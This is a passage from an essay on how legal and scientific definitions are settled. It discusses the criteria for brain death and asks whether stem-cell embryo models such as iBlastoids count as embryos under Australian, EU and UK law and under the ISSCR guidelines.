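But purposes can't be the whole explanation. If legislators had cared only about hospital beds and organs, they would have adopted Veatch's definition, which counts many more patients as dead. They rejected it, partly because doctors can't be sure that such patients are unconscious. By one estimate in the Council's report, doctors misdiagnose about a third of patients in a chronic vegetative state. Alexander Capron, who directed the presidential commission, said the criterion was a choice, but not an arbitrary one, because there were biological reasons for it. That seems to me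 the best description, because the facts and the established use of the word ruled out most definitions, and people chose among the few that were left.

### Embryos without fertilisation

In 2021 José Polo's team at Monash University in Australia reported that they had reprogrammed adult skin cells and grown them into tiny hollow balls resembling blastocysts, which are human embryos about five or six days after fertilisation. The team called the balls iBlastoids. They are one kind of stem-cell-based embryo model, a structure that forms when stem cells, given the right chemical signals, organise themselves somewhat as the cells of an embryo do. An iBlastoid has counterparts of the cells that become the body and those that become the placenta, but it lacks the membrane that surrounds an early blastocyst, and some of its cells match none in a normal embryo.

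A genome test cannot show whether an iBlastoid is a human embryo, because the skin cells it came from also have human DNA. Until recently, a definition by fertilisation would have been enough, since every human embryo came from an egg and a sperm. An iBlastoid does not, so this definition excludes it.

Australian law also counts something as a human embryo if a process other than fertilisation started its organised development, it has a human genome, and it has the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears. The primitive streak is a line of cells that forms after about two weeks and marks where the body's axis will be. Legislators wrote this definition years before anyone had made an iBlastoid. In 2021 the committee that licenses embryo research in Australia decided that iBlastoids met it, so scientists there need a licence to make them.

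Definitions by origin and by potential disagree about several other things too:

| | Began with fertilisation | Could reach the primitive streak | Could become a baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy fertilised egg | yes | yes | yes |
| Fertilised egg with a chromosome error that soon stops its growth | yes | no | no |
| Cloned embryo | no | probably | unknown in humans |
| Unfertilised egg that chemicals have caused to divide | no | possibly | no, as far as anyone knows |
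| iBlastoid | no | unknown | unknown, but doubtful |

Biologists could fill in some of these blanks. In 2023, researchers in China put similar embryo models, made from monkey cells, into the wombs of eight monkeys. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, but none of the models developed into a fetus. Nobody could ethically do this with human models. Even the Australian test is awkward to apply, because the direct way to find out whether an iBlastoid can reach the primitive streak stage is to grow it until it does, and by then the researchers have made what the law calls an embryo.

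Two rulings by the European Union's highest court show how much biology can settle once people have chosen a test. In 2011 the court ruled that an unfertilised egg made to divide was a human embryo under patent law, because it could begin to develop as a fertilised egg does. In 2014 it considered evidence that such eggs can't complete their development, and ruled that such an egg is not an embryo if it lacks the inherent capacity to become a human being. This evidence mattered because the judges had chosen potential as the test. It would have been irrelevant under a definition based on fertilisation, and it might have led to a different answer under the Australian definition, which requires only the potential to reach the primitive streak.

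### Rules for embryo models

British judges faced a similar problem with cloning. An Act of 1990 described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and opponents of cloning argued that the Act didn't cover cloned embryos, which would have left them unregulated. A court agreed in 2001, but the House of Lords rejected the argument in 2003. Lord Bingham explained that a law about dogs can't apply to cats, but it can apply to animals that people came to regard as dogs only after Parliament passed it. The judges thought a cloned embryo was the same kind of thing as a fertilised one, and that Parliament had meant to regulate things of that kind.

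Parliament later removed the phrase about fertilisation. The Act now defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", including an egg undergoing any process that could result in one. An iBlastoid doesn't come from an egg, so the Act covers it only if it is a live human embryo, and the definition gives no way to decide that. In practice, British scientists don't treat today's embryo models as embryos, and since 2024 they have had a voluntary code under which a committee reviews each project.

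The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries and universities follow, has tried to regulate the models without settling whether they are embryos. In 2021 it divided them into integrated models, which could represent a whole embryo, and non-integrated models, which represented only part of one. Its 2025 update dropped this distinction. All three-dimensional models now need a clear scientific purpose, a defined end point and suitable oversight. The guidelines forbid researchers to put human models into the womb of a person or an animal, or to grow them outside the body until they might be able to survive. Like newly coined terms, these rules make the word "embryo" less important, but the society still had to decide what to forbid.

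Supporters of a hidden fact have a better argument about embryos than about death. If an iBlastoid ever grew into a healthy baby, nearly everyone would say it had been an embryo all along and that calling it a model had been a mistake. In 2023 the stem-cell biologist Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed a legal definition along these lines, in which an embryo is a group of human cells that could form a fetus if other tissues did the work of the placenta and the womb. They suggested first testing whether animal embryo models could grow into live, fertile animals.

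But every potential depends on some help. A fertilised egg in a dish needs a womb, and a skin cell apparently needs a laboratory to turn it into an iBlastoid. The question of how much help to allow also arose earlier, for newborns and heaps of raw materials. Researchers can also control potential directly. They could disable a gene in the original skin cells so that a model could never form a heart, and it would then fail Rivron's test however closely it resembled an embryo in other ways. Some people would say this avoids making an embryo, others would say it makes an embryo and damages it, and the two groups could want different laws even if they agreed about every gene and cell.
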